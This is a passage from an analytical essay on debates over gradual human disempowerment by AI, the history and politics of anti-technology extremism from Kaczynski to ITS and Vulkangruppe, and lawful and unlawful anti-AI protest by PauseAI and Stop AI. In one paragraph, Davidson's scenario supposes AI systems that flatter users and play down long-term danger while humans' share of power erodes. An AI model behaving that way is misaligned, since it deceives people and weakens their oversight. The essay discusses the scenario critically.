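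Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they do. He examined Kulveit's paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to add up until society collapses. Jedlička argued that both papers describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows a process down, as when job losses provoke strikes that lead to new rules. In his view, both papers treat people as passive.

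Jedlička gives several reasons to expect conflict over AI. Luddites broke looms and frames, and farm workers in the Swing Riots of the 1830s broke threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. The workers whom AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He can imagine "AI loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing an organised resistance.

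Forecasts can also change what happens. Jedlička compared AI with a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction of disempowerment could instead prove false if it frightened people into preventing the outcome. He also doubted that AI would spread evenly across the world, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

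Davidson doubted that the people at the top would lose power to AI. He argued that if AI systems earned no wages, all the income would go to their owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half. Because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, the people in charge should be able to reach an agreement, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them of the danger. They would also have time to respond to a gradual danger, whereas by the time a sudden takeover is apparent, it may be too late.

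Kulveit's side can best reply that resistance worked in the past because institutions needed people. The writers' strike hurt the studios because they needed scripts, and governments took the lead out of petrol partly because they needed the support of the people it was poisoning. These cases count against Ellul, who thought that institutions merely adjusted to technology. Kulveit and his colleagues can accept them, because they claim only that AI would remove this need for people, which gave strikes and votes their force. Jedlička's historical examples are also weaker than they look, since they come from times when employers still needed workers, and the Luddites lost even then.

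Defenders of the theory also doubted that people with formal power keep control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Human owners of AI might end up the same way. Someone objected that kings had not lost power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those three. That history suggests open conflict more than unnoticed drift, which supports Jedlička.

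They also replied that living without work is less secure. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner may starve without her pension. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, they would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed them.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the theory and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world. People who let AI run more of their affairs get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that make this seem right, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims. They come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger. Each person who does this gains on the others, while humanity's total share shrinks. This explains why people might fail to coordinate even with good advice available, since they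 would no longer want to hear it. But it requires most people, including those with the most to lose, to ignore that advice for years.

Norway is a hopeful case for the critics. It was already a strong democracy when it discovered a large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one while growing rich on oil. Good institutions may therefore survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so it has never faced the full problem of a state that doesn't depend on its people.

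Kulveit's argument is weakest as a forecast, because it includes too little about how people would fight back and relies on much the same thing happening everywhere. It is stronger as a warning about timing, because voters and workers still have the power they would lose under the theory and could use it to write rules that are hard to undo later. For this reason, the token-tax paper recommends that governments pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

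## Who took up the fight against technology, and is it left or right?

People on both the left and the right have taken up the fight against technology. Most neo-Luddites are peaceful, and many come from the environmental and anti-corporate left. Those who use or advocate violence include anarchists, eco-extremists who despise humanity, and neo-Nazis. Many of them admire Kaczynski, but he fell out with all three groups and thought that both left-wing and right-wing causes distracted people from fighting technology.

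### Neo-Luddites and the law

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. She had just finished a book about "technology survivors", people who had fallen ill after exposure to asbestos, pesticides, radiation or harmful contraceptives. She thought they resembled the original Luddites because both had suffered from things other people had introduced in the name of progress.

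Glendinning called for dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, genetic engineering, and television. She thought computers harmed the workers who made them, strengthened central political power and cut people off from direct experience of life. Yet she also wrote that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". She wanted people to design the technologies they used, on a scale they could understand. Her examples were local solar, wind and water power.

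She probably could not have had both. Little of the industrial economy of 1990 would have survived without synthetic chemicals, computers and electromagnetic devices, and manufacturers need the chemical industry to make solar panels. Ellul and Kaczynski claimed that the parts of technology are inseparable. Their claim is a more convincing objection to a programme that would remove so much at once than to a ban on one product.

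Glendinning put her hopes in a new worldview and did not explain how anyone would carry out the dismantling. Her examples of resistance included villagers in India who hugged trees and a woman who attacked a weapons computer with a crowbar at an air base in California. She therefore accepted some damage to property, though she mentioned no attacks on people.

The writer Kirkpatrick Sale did the most to present all this as a movement. In a survey reprinted in Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, he counted about three dozen national groups of victims of technology in the United States. He also included anti-nuclear campaigners, opponents of supersonic airliners, French farmers protesting against a trade agreement, and saboteurs who wrecked logging equipment. Many of these people would not have called themselves Luddites, and because the category includes opponents of a trade agreement,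 we can't learn much from it about what people think of technology.

One of Sale's cases closely resembles that of the original Luddites. In eastern India, the government took common land for a coal mine and promised jobs to the people who had lived off it. Some of the men carried coal to railway wagons in baskets on their heads, until machines replaced them in late 1990. About fifteen thousand supporters joined these men in a ten-day sit-in. When some of the men later went back to loading by hand, police fired on the crowd and killed one of them. Somebody then disabled the mechanical loaders, but the company repaired or replaced them, and the men never got their jobs back.

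Sale smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage in January 1995. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* noted that no police came, whereas the government had sent 14,000 soldiers against the weavers. It described Sale's act as a performance and, "in a creepier sense", the Unabomber's killings as one too.

Later that year the FBI asked Sale to review the Unabomber's manuscript. In an extract from his review that *The Nation* republished as *April 3, 1996* (Sale, 2015), he agreed that reform was not enough and that a revolution might sometimes be necessary. But Sale could not work out what sort of revolution the Unabomber wanted. The Unabomber repeatedly assured readers that it need not be violent, and in a footnote he wrote about a gradual and painless change of attitudes, yet he had been killing people and took the French and Russian revolutions as his models.

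The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995), published the same week, reached a similar conclusion. It argued that many people shared the bomber's fear that industrial society was heading for collapse, but very few shared his belief that killing could bring it down. It also urged readers to look at the conditions that produce such hatred, above all the feeling of having no control over one's life. That feeling may partly explain the bombings, but hardly any of the millions of people who have it send bombs.

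Ten days after Kaczynski's arrest, neo-Luddites met peacefully in Barnesville, Ohio, for what they called the Second Luddite Congress. In *Beardless in Barnesville*, Glenn (1996) recalled arriving with low expectations because the only neo-Luddites he had met were technophobes and publicity-seeking intellectuals who typed their manifestos on laptops.

The clearest lawful heir to Kaczynski's programme is Anti-Tech Resistance, now called Anti-Tech Revolution, which activists in France founded in 2022. It takes much of its theory from his books. In November 2024 its members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes. In its press release, the group called the development of AI a threat to the human species and complained that two chip manufacturers near Grenoble polluted 29,000 cubic metres of water a day.

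A blockade is close to the limit of what the law allows, but it hurts nobody. The bigger difficulty is that a lawful movement would need the consent of people who depend on the system for food, heating and medicine. Kaczynski avoided this by leaving the decision to a committed minority.

Members of the American group Deep Green Resistance, founded in 2011, work openly themselves but call on others to attack infrastructure in secret. The group has also argued that lethal violence is justified, though as of 2024 Fleming knew of no case of it acting on this.

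### From Toulouse to Berlin

Sabotage of computers predates Kaczynski's manifesto. A French group called the Committee for Liquidation or Subversion of Computers (CLODO) attacked computer companies around Toulouse in 1980 and 1983. *Détruire ou altérer le fonctionnement des machines numériques* (Cadon, 2021) includes the burning of the computer centre at the prefecture, the national government's local office, among the group's attacks. CLODO's members said that they worked in computing and that those in power used computers to keep files on people, control them and repress them. The damage was to property, and the police never identified the group's members.

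CLODO has no known link to Kaczynski, who was still an anonymous bomber at the time, and it was not clearly against technology itself. The French researcher Félix Tréguer groups its arsonists with the hackers of Germany's Chaos Computer Club and with Italian media activists. He describes them all as technically skilled people who opposed how society was being computerised, through sabotage or by putting the machines to other uses.

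Individualists Tending to the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, took much more from Kaczynski. The group appeared in Mexico in 2011 and sent bombs to scientists who worked on nanotechnology. One exploded at the Monterrey Institute of Technology that August. According to Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger*, one scientist escaped with light burns, while shrapnel pierced another's chest and lung. The authorities first suspected a criminal gang or a disgruntled student.

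*Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an overview from the American security publication HSToday, attributes ITS's use of mail bombs directly to Kaczynski's example and finds his ideas in the group's early statements. ITS announced a war on science and the technological system, and said it saw no difference between innocent and guilty people. Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012. ITS later gave up hope of victory and declared war on the human race as well as on civilisation. Kaczynski had wanted a collapse so that people could live freely afterwards, a goal ITS had by then abandoned while still using his methods.

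It is hard to establish which attacks ITS has carried out. Groups using its name have appeared in Chile, Argentina and Brazil, and ITS has falsely claimed several murders in the United States. Mexican investigators rejected most of the claims they examined and attributed the attacks to other groups or to ordinary crime. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, attributes the 2011 killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico to ITS. Given its record of false claims, ITS's word alone should not be enough to establish that it killed him. ITS has good reason to exaggerate, because each false claim that a newspaper repeats makes a small group look international.

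In Europe most of the attackers have been anarchists. In 2012 members of the Informal Anarchist Federation shot and wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in Genoa. They blamed his industry, and science more generally, for leading people towards destruction. An Italian court convicted two men, so the attribution doesn't rest only on the group's claim of responsibility. The choice of victim resembles Kaczynski's, but anarchists had been attacking powerful individuals for more than a century and did not need to learn the tactic from him.

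The anarchist magazine *325*, founded in 2003, shows how technology became more important to this milieu. GNET (2025), an academic network that studies extremism and technology, describes the magazine as a hub for theory, news and statements claiming responsibility for attacks. Its earlier issues covered anti-capitalism and support for prisoners, but the tenth to twelfth concentrated on technology. The magazine disappeared after police seized its server, then returned in 2025 with an issue that included an essay on AI as a threat to human existence.

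Some anarchists follow Kaczynski more directly. In spring 2026 Italian police detained an anarcho-primitivist in Rome, meaning someone who wants to abolish civilisation as well as the state. According to Lubrano, the suspect is accused of planning terrorist acts under Kaczynski's influence and of running an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Most people who follow a page about Kaczynski do not intend to copy him.

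German saboteurs have caused the greatest disruption. In June 2025 arsonists attacked a microchip factory in Berlin, and HSToday links the attack to alarm about AI in magazines such as *325*. Vulkangruppe, which sabotaged Tesla in 2024, has attacked infrastructure in and around Berlin at least seven times, by HSToday's count. Its attack in January 2026 cut off more than 45,000 homes, 2,200 businesses and four hospitals. The case against the group rests largely on statements posted in its name.

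In its statement about Tesla, Vulkangruppe complained of predatory capitalism, the exploitation of workers, environmental damage and surveillance. Kaczynski also condemned environmental damage and surveillance, but so do many people who have never read him, and he thought it a serious mistake to blame capitalism. The link to him is therefore weak. Unlike Kaczynski, Vulkangruppe attacks property rather than people, but this difference matters less when the property supplies a hospital, because damaging it can endanger patients.

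### Was Kaczynski on the left or the right?

In December 2025 several left-wing and environmental groups in Lille published a warning about Anti-Tech Resistance, whose members had recently arrived in the city. Its title suggested that the movement was half fascist and half reactionary. The groups accused the movement of taking up Kaczynski's ideas, calling itself neither left nor right, and ignoring class, feminism, racism and disability. They thought the problem with machines was who owned and directed them, and they wanted people to take over the machines and use automation to work less.

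*Lille : l'« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, by the French anti-industrial collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, defended the movement. The collective had a stake in the dispute, because the Lille groups had attacked it too. It replied that people can reject technological progress without wanting to go backwards, and that French communists had similarly accused the early environmentalists of distracting workers in 1973. It called Kaczynski's killings stupid and repugnant but recommended his manifesto. It also recalled having coffee with the man in Lille who was supposedly a fascist threat, and described him as a friendly, long-haired science teacher who lived in his van and wanted to stop the spread of AI.

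"Reactionary" has two meanings in this quarrel. Anti-Tech Resistance is reactionary in the literal sense because it wants people to return to pre-industrial technology. That doesn't settle whether it is hostile to women or minorities. Extinction Rebellion activists in France go further than the Lille groups in their notes on reactionary ecology, writing that Anti-Tech Resistance rejects feminism, anti-racism and gay and transgender rights. Leaving a cause out of a programme is different from opposing it, although people who depend on that cause may not care much about the difference. Pièces et main d'œuvre didn't help its friends by mocking the vocabulary of anti-racist and transgender activists in the same article.

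Since the movement takes so much from Kaczynski, the dispute is partly about his politics. After an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, many on the left blamed the Republican Party and the gun lobby. When Kaczynski's manifesto appeared that September, conservatives blamed environmentalists in return. Tony Snow, a Fox News host, said it sounded like Vice President Al Gore's book on the environment. Fleming thinks the label "ecoterrorist" is largely a leftover from that argument.

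Scholars also used the label. Brett Barnett's *20 Years Later* (2015) described the manifesto as radical environmentalist rhetoric that might influence later extremists. The label affects statistics. A study of 11,562 illegal acts connected with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found only four fatal attacks, three of them by Kaczynski. HSToday counts at least 189 attacks by the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, including arson that caused $12 million of damage at a ski resort, but no deaths.

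Fleming's comparison helps explain why the label doesn't fit. Radical environmentalists value all life for its own sake and tend to see nature as cooperative, which discourages them from killing. Kaczynski saw nature as a struggle, and cared more about whether people could live freely in a place than whether it was unspoilt. In a 2004 letter, he said he preferred abandoned land, even if loggers or miners had ravaged it, to a national park, because on abandoned land a person could hunt, build a shelter and cook over a fire without supervision.

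Kaczynski had even less in common with green anarchists, who oppose civilisation as well as the state. The anarcho-primitivist John Zerzan became one of his closest allies, although Zerzan objected that mail bombs might kill children or postal workers. But anarchists put equality at the centre of their politics, while Kaczynski wanted a small, committed core to lead the revolution. In 2001 he told Zerzan that anyone who thought women's issues or gay rights more important should leave the fight against technology to people who were serious about it. Zerzan replied that different kinds of oppression were connected. Fulano's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, an anarchist reply from 1996, had already rejected a single overriding goal in favour of "many complex, interrelated aims". Kaczynski later said that calling himself an anarchist had been a big mistake, and that he had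 known very little about the movement.

The historian Peter Staudenmaier has made the most careful case for placing Kaczynski on the right. According to Fleming, Staudenmaier argued in 2021 that the manifesto belongs to a German tradition of conservative attacks on modern civilisation, alongside the work of Ludwig Klages, Oswald Spengler and Friedrich Georg Jünger. Staudenmaier admitted there was little sign Kaczynski had known their work, and relied on the resemblance between their ideas and the manifesto's. He thought this was the best anyone could do with so little direct information about what Kaczynski had read.

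In decades of papers from the cabin and letters from prison, Fleming found no evidence that Kaczynski had read any of the three or even heard of them. Fleming also thinks the resemblance is superficial, because Kaczynski lacked two of the ideas that right-wing ecologists care about most, racial or national solidarity and population control. Spengler feared that other races would use modern technology to overtake white people, whereas Kaczynski mocked Americans who panicked about Japan selling more cars (paragraph 195 of the manifesto). In paragraph 205, he advised revolutionaries to have as many children as they could.

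Fleming is more convincing about sources. The resemblance is harder to judge, because it depends on what makes an ideology right-wing. Readers who think race and nation are essential will agree with Fleming, while those who think contempt for equality is enough will find plenty of it in Kaczynski, and will understand why the anarchist newspaper *Fifth Estate* called his comments about the left "fascistic". Although Kaczynski regarded overpopulation as a symptom of technology and not as the main problem, he also wrote in 2009 that he would prefer a world with a thousandth of its population, or about seven million people.

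The strongest evidence that Kaczynski belonged to neither side comes from asking, as Fleming proposes, what would have changed his mind about technology. A green anarchist might accept machines that made people more equal, and an eco-fascist might accept machines that only their own nation controlled. Kaczynski conceded in paragraph 139 that a rational plan might one day solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the system because he thought such planning was incompatible with freedom.

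### "Uncle Ted" and the far right

The far right has used Kaczynski anyway. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied passages from Kaczynski into his manifesto and changed "leftists" to terms such as "cultural Marxists". The man who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski, as ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) recounts.

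Both killers used Kaczynski's attacks on leftists, who he said suffered from feelings of inferiority. A racist can use those passages without accepting anything Kaczynski wrote about machines. The Buffalo attacker took his environmental argument from the 2019 manifesto of the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, rather than from Kaczynski. That manifesto described immigration as a form of environmental warfare.

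Kaczynski's theory matters more to the online subculture that calls him "Uncle Ted". Eco-fascists claim to protect nature on behalf of a supposedly superior race, and many belong to a wider neo-Nazi scene that believes in accelerationism, the idea that violence can speed up the collapse of society. ICCT found that members of this scene on the messaging service Telegram treated Kaczynski as one of a "holy trinity", alongside Breivik and the Oklahoma City bomber. They made memes with his face and included his books on reading lists. One user wished him a happy eightieth birthday and hoped he would reach 88, which is neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler".

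Part of Kaczynski's appeal is his image as a man who moved to a cabin in the woods and fought back. But his strategy also suits accelerationists, because he wanted revolutionaries to increase social tensions until society began to break down, rather than try to persuade the majority. Neo-Nazis want a white state to follow the breakdown, whereas Kaczynski wanted no industrial state at all, but both aims give a reason to attack power stations.

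Eco-fascists have so far done little to put the theory into practice. The Green Brigade, a small eco-fascist group, burned a Swedish mink farm in 2020. But racism influences eco-fascists' choice of targets much more than Kaczynski does. ICCT cites the researcher Kiernan Christ, who observed that self-described eco-fascists attack the same people and places as other far-right terrorists and don't attack pipelines or dams.

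Kaczynski wanted nothing to do with eco-fascists. In a 2020 essay, "Ecofascism: An Aberrant Branch of Leftism", he complained that they were as fixated on race as ordinary leftists. He wrote that the anti-technology movement had to reduce divisions between ethnic groups and promote racial and cultural mixing. ICCT treats this as revolutionary strategy, and much of it was, since he thought the revolution had to be worldwide. But Fleming quotes a 2018 letter in which Kaczynski opposed any notion that one race or sex was superior to another. He also called Nazism a "kook ideology".

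Kaczynski's title also shows how broadly he had come to use the word "leftism". If eco-fascists are leftists, the word covers almost anyone with a political goal other than destroying technology. But he had spent many pages of the manifesto attacking the left, and those pages were enough to appeal to far-right readers.

### His advice on using other movements

Kaczynski thought other movements might still be useful. In his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he advised anti-technology organisers to separate themselves clearly from radical environmentalists and anarcho-primitivists, but he also saw reasons to work inside an environmental group. Organisers could find recruits there, spread their ideas, gain training and experience, or even take over the group. They had to understand that their purpose was "solely to win advantages for anti-tech".

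He had been doing this since the 1970s, when he wrote to Friends of the Earth in the hope of meeting people who shared his views on technology, although he did not think the group did any good. He later wrote an essay of advice for Earth First!, the radical group whose members sabotaged logging equipment. He told them to "get out of the woods" and attack the structures that kept the system running, and suggested they give half of their journal to subjects such as computers, propaganda and genetic engineering. Fleming reads this as an attempt to change the group's purpose under the pretence of helping it.

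The advice follows from his belief that nothing matters except ending the technological system. On that view, a campaign to save a forest is useful only as a source of recruits. The same advice would apply to protest groups that oppose one technology, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, because their members already distrust part of the system.

It also makes life harder for admirers of the book who want to work honestly with others. French environmentalists who know of it have reason to be wary of an Anti-Tech Resistance member's motives for attending their meetings, but that is not evidence that anyone has infiltrated them. The movement has also acted openly at least once, in February 2025, when members disrupted a meeting of other AI critics in Paris because the organisers had invited the city's mayor, whom the members regarded as a supporter of AI.

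### What the violent strands share

Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of beliefs that people can add to very different politics. He finds it among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists such as ITS, and eco-fascists. All of them see technology as a single megamachine, but they disagree about what it does. Anarchists think a technological elite is using it to build a "prison-society". Eco-extremists see it as a cosmic enemy of nature, and eco-fascists think it cuts a race off from its land.

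According to GNET, these movements count people, physical equipment and the belief in progress as "cogs in the machine". This helps explain the violence, because anyone who accepts the idea can regard an attack on a scientist as another way of damaging equipment.

Lubrano also finds that all three want to protect something natural or human, such as individual freedom, wild nature or an imagined racial past. This is the least convincing part of his account. It describes the anarchists fairly well, but ITS has declared war on the human race, and eco-fascists want to protect only their own part of humanity.

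All three also expect an apocalypse, though each expects a different kind. Anarchists believe that a war between the supporters and opponents of technology has already begun. Eco-fascists look forward to a race war that will purify society. Eco-extremists say they have no interest in revolution, but they expect industrial civilisation to destroy itself and are glad to contribute to its destruction.

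Finally, they try to hasten the collapse through individuals or small cells that act without central leadership. Anarchists work this way partly because they oppose hierarchy, while the far right adopted it because the police find it harder to break up a movement with no leaders. It is also hard to prove who is responsible, since anyone can carry out an attack, or claim one, in a group's name.

Lubrano worries that these shared beliefs could bring together people who would otherwise be enemies. There is a little evidence of this. According to HSToday, an ITS leader admitted in an interview to learning from how neo-Nazi groups organise, and ITS praised the Christchurch shootings. But learning from another group takes much less cooperation than planning an attack together, and a German anarchist who sabotages Tesla in the name of exploited workers has little reason to trust a neo-Nazi.

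Kaczynski is the figure the three milieus are most likely to share, and Lubrano thinks his writings influence all of them. That influence seems to require little agreement, since Kaczynski disowned ITS in 2012 and the eco-fascists in 2020, and regretted ever having called himself an anarchist.

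## How far do today's anti-AI protest groups go?

Most people who protest against AI obey the law. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, openly breaks it by blocking office doors, and its members accept arrest. Stop AI and the larger PauseAI both reject violence, but in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because one of Stop AI's founders had allegedly threatened its staff. Opposition to data centres, which is mostly about bills, water, noise and land, draws in many people who never joined either group.

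### PauseAI and its lawful methods

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group took the idea for its name from an open letter the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Goldman reported that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants governments to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has local chapters in many places.

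PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, runs it from Berkeley. When a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026, she was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She described that work as "democratic change through democratic means".

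PauseAI forbids its volunteers to trespass, chain themselves to doors or stop people getting to work, tactics that other protest movements regard as routine. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has described a typical protest as people standing in one place and perhaps giving a speech.

### Stop AI's blockades

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who both found this too tame, met through PauseAI. Kirchner was a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle. Reichstadter had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. They bonded over civil resistance and direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Elmore told Goldman that they wanted to break the law, so "I kicked them out." Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

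The new group planned its first well-publicised sit-in for 21 October 2024, at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office. In its press release, the group claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. An organiser who commented on the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The organiser's view is easier to believe, since programmers can work from home and OpenAI's models run in data centres far from its office.

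The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, and several people sat down in front. Police officers told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* pointed out, so the blockade can't have disrupted much work and any effect had to come from the publicity.

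In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a response, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Two other men fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, and one of them, Michaël Trazzi, stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

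According to UnHerd, Reichstadter left Stop AI the month before his fast, after internal disputes, though news reports often call the fast a Stop AI protest. Stop AI now says it removed him in 2025. But he was back on the steps of City Hall with its members in 2026, so it is unclear how separate the group is from its best-known activist.

Stop AI got its widest publicity before the Kirchner affair from a lawful act, serving Sam Altman with a subpoena. A member of the defendants' legal team served it in early November 2025, while Altman was on stage in a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The defendants wanted Altman to testify about the dangers of AI at their trial. A court quashed the subpoena in December.

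### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

On 28 October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall wanted to offer people hope, while Kirchner preferred a gloomier message. At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a coming demonstration and walked out, saying he would carry on alone.

That evening, Hall told The Atlantic, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might buy with it. Hall alleges that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head, and he went to hospital to be checked for concussion.

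Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but said he no longer thought non-violence was working. Hall remembered him saying that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", which Futurism also reported. Members called the police, but nothing came of it. For a few days the group tried to deal with the matter privately, and it decided that Kirchner could no longer be a member.

Before dawn on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted online that he had left Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. His bicycle was gone, but he had left his laptop and phone. They warned the police and several AI companies that he might be dangerous.

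OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. Callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", and an internal police alert described him as armed and dangerous. A member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat, according to a Wired report quoted by Techdirt. Staff still had to take off their badges when leaving the building and avoid clothes with the company's logo.

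Some later accounts claimed more than the evidence supported. City Journal wrote that Kirchner had wanted the money for a weapon. In its own statement, published on 22 November, Stop AI said only that the assault victim feared Kirchner might get one. City Journal was more careful about an emergency call reporting a man making threats near one of OpenAI's offices, noting that nobody had established whether the man was Kirchner.

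No attack on OpenAI followed, and Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026. His friends doubted that he was a danger to the public. They thought he was probably hiding, hurt and embarrassed, and they worried about his health. Before her trial in 2026, his co-defendant Wynd Kaufmyn used a livestream to ask him to get in touch.

Nearly everything known about Kirchner's change of mind comes from people who had just fallen out with him. Hall showed The Atlantic an emergency room discharge form, which supports his claim that he was hurt. But nobody has heard Kirchner's side, and no court has tested the allegations.

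### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She and her co-defendants, Kirchner and Reichstadter, readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors. They took misdemeanour charges to trial to win attention for their cause, and Stop AI said this would be the first time a jury had considered the threat of extinction from AI. In December 2025, before the trial, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, allegedly in breach of a judge's order to stay away.

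Kaufmyn became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Reichstadter had made the same argument at the door in February 2025, claiming "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives.

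In California, the necessity defence requires, among other things, an emergency and the lack of any adequate legal alternative. The second requirement was always going to be hard to meet, because the police had offered the protesters a legal place to stand a few feet away and PauseAI US was already taking the same fears to Congress. Kaufmyn could have replied that an alternative is adequate only if it works in time, but would then have had to persuade a court that catastrophe was close and that chaining a door on a Saturday would help prevent it.

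Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, but in June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, beginning on 14 August. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

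Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduced Kaufmyn, by then 69, as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. She may be the first to serve a sentence for it, but Reichstadter had already been held without bail in the county jail in December. "I'm not the one that should be in jail," Kaufmyn said, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

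### Data centres and the wider backlash

Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, had never been politically active until they learned that a company planned to build a data centre 300 yards from their home. Worried that it would drain the local aquifers, they campaigned to unseat three county officials who had supported it. The Miami Herald describes them as part of a national movement that includes parents' groups, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists. The movement's best-known supporters range from Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists met in Virginia to voice their fears about data centres.

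Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these campaigns, counted 142 local groups in 24 states in its first report, which covered the period to March 2025. It listed $18 billion worth of projects that developers had abandoned or authorities had stopped amid local opposition, and another $46 billion worth that were delayed. From then until June 2025, the total for stopped and delayed projects was $98 billion. Local opponents didn't cause all of these setbacks, since projects also stall for lack of power or money, and delayed data centres may still open. But residents have held up far more computing capacity than the protesters who sat in front of OpenAI's doors.

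Opponents of data centres have an advantage over Stop AI. Like the nuclear power stations that Brown and Duguid wrote about, a data centre needs land, water, a grid connection and usually planning permission, so a county board can refuse it. But a developer who loses in Indiana can try Ohio, and a local refusal does not limit what the company may train on the computers it already has.

Other protesters object to how people use AI, or to who profits from it. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a protest held after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the American military's main supplier of AI. The week before, hundreds of people had marched outside the offices of several AI companies. An anti-capitalist case for resistance in Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes AI as a weapon that corporations and governments use in a class war. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising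 and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) noted that anger about jobs and the environment had been building for years and was much more widespread than fear of extinction.

People with these motives also break the law. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 students occupied OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington for two hours, until police removed and arrested 13 of them. One protester told Common Dreams that their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water. The students used much the same tactic as Stop AI for different reasons, so taking part in a sit-in is, on its own, weak evidence that someone expects the end of the world.

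### Who wants less technology and who wants safer AI

PauseAI wants safer AI, and a sound proof of safety would satisfy most of its members. Stop AI is stricter and wants a permanent ban. Kirchner told KQED in February 2025 that this was because nobody could prove that something smarter than people would "stay safe forever". The group's position is still narrow. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, its members called for a stop to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, although some news reports say that the group wants to ban AI altogether. The members would leave the rest of modern technology alone, and Kaufmyn herself spent her career teaching people to use computers.

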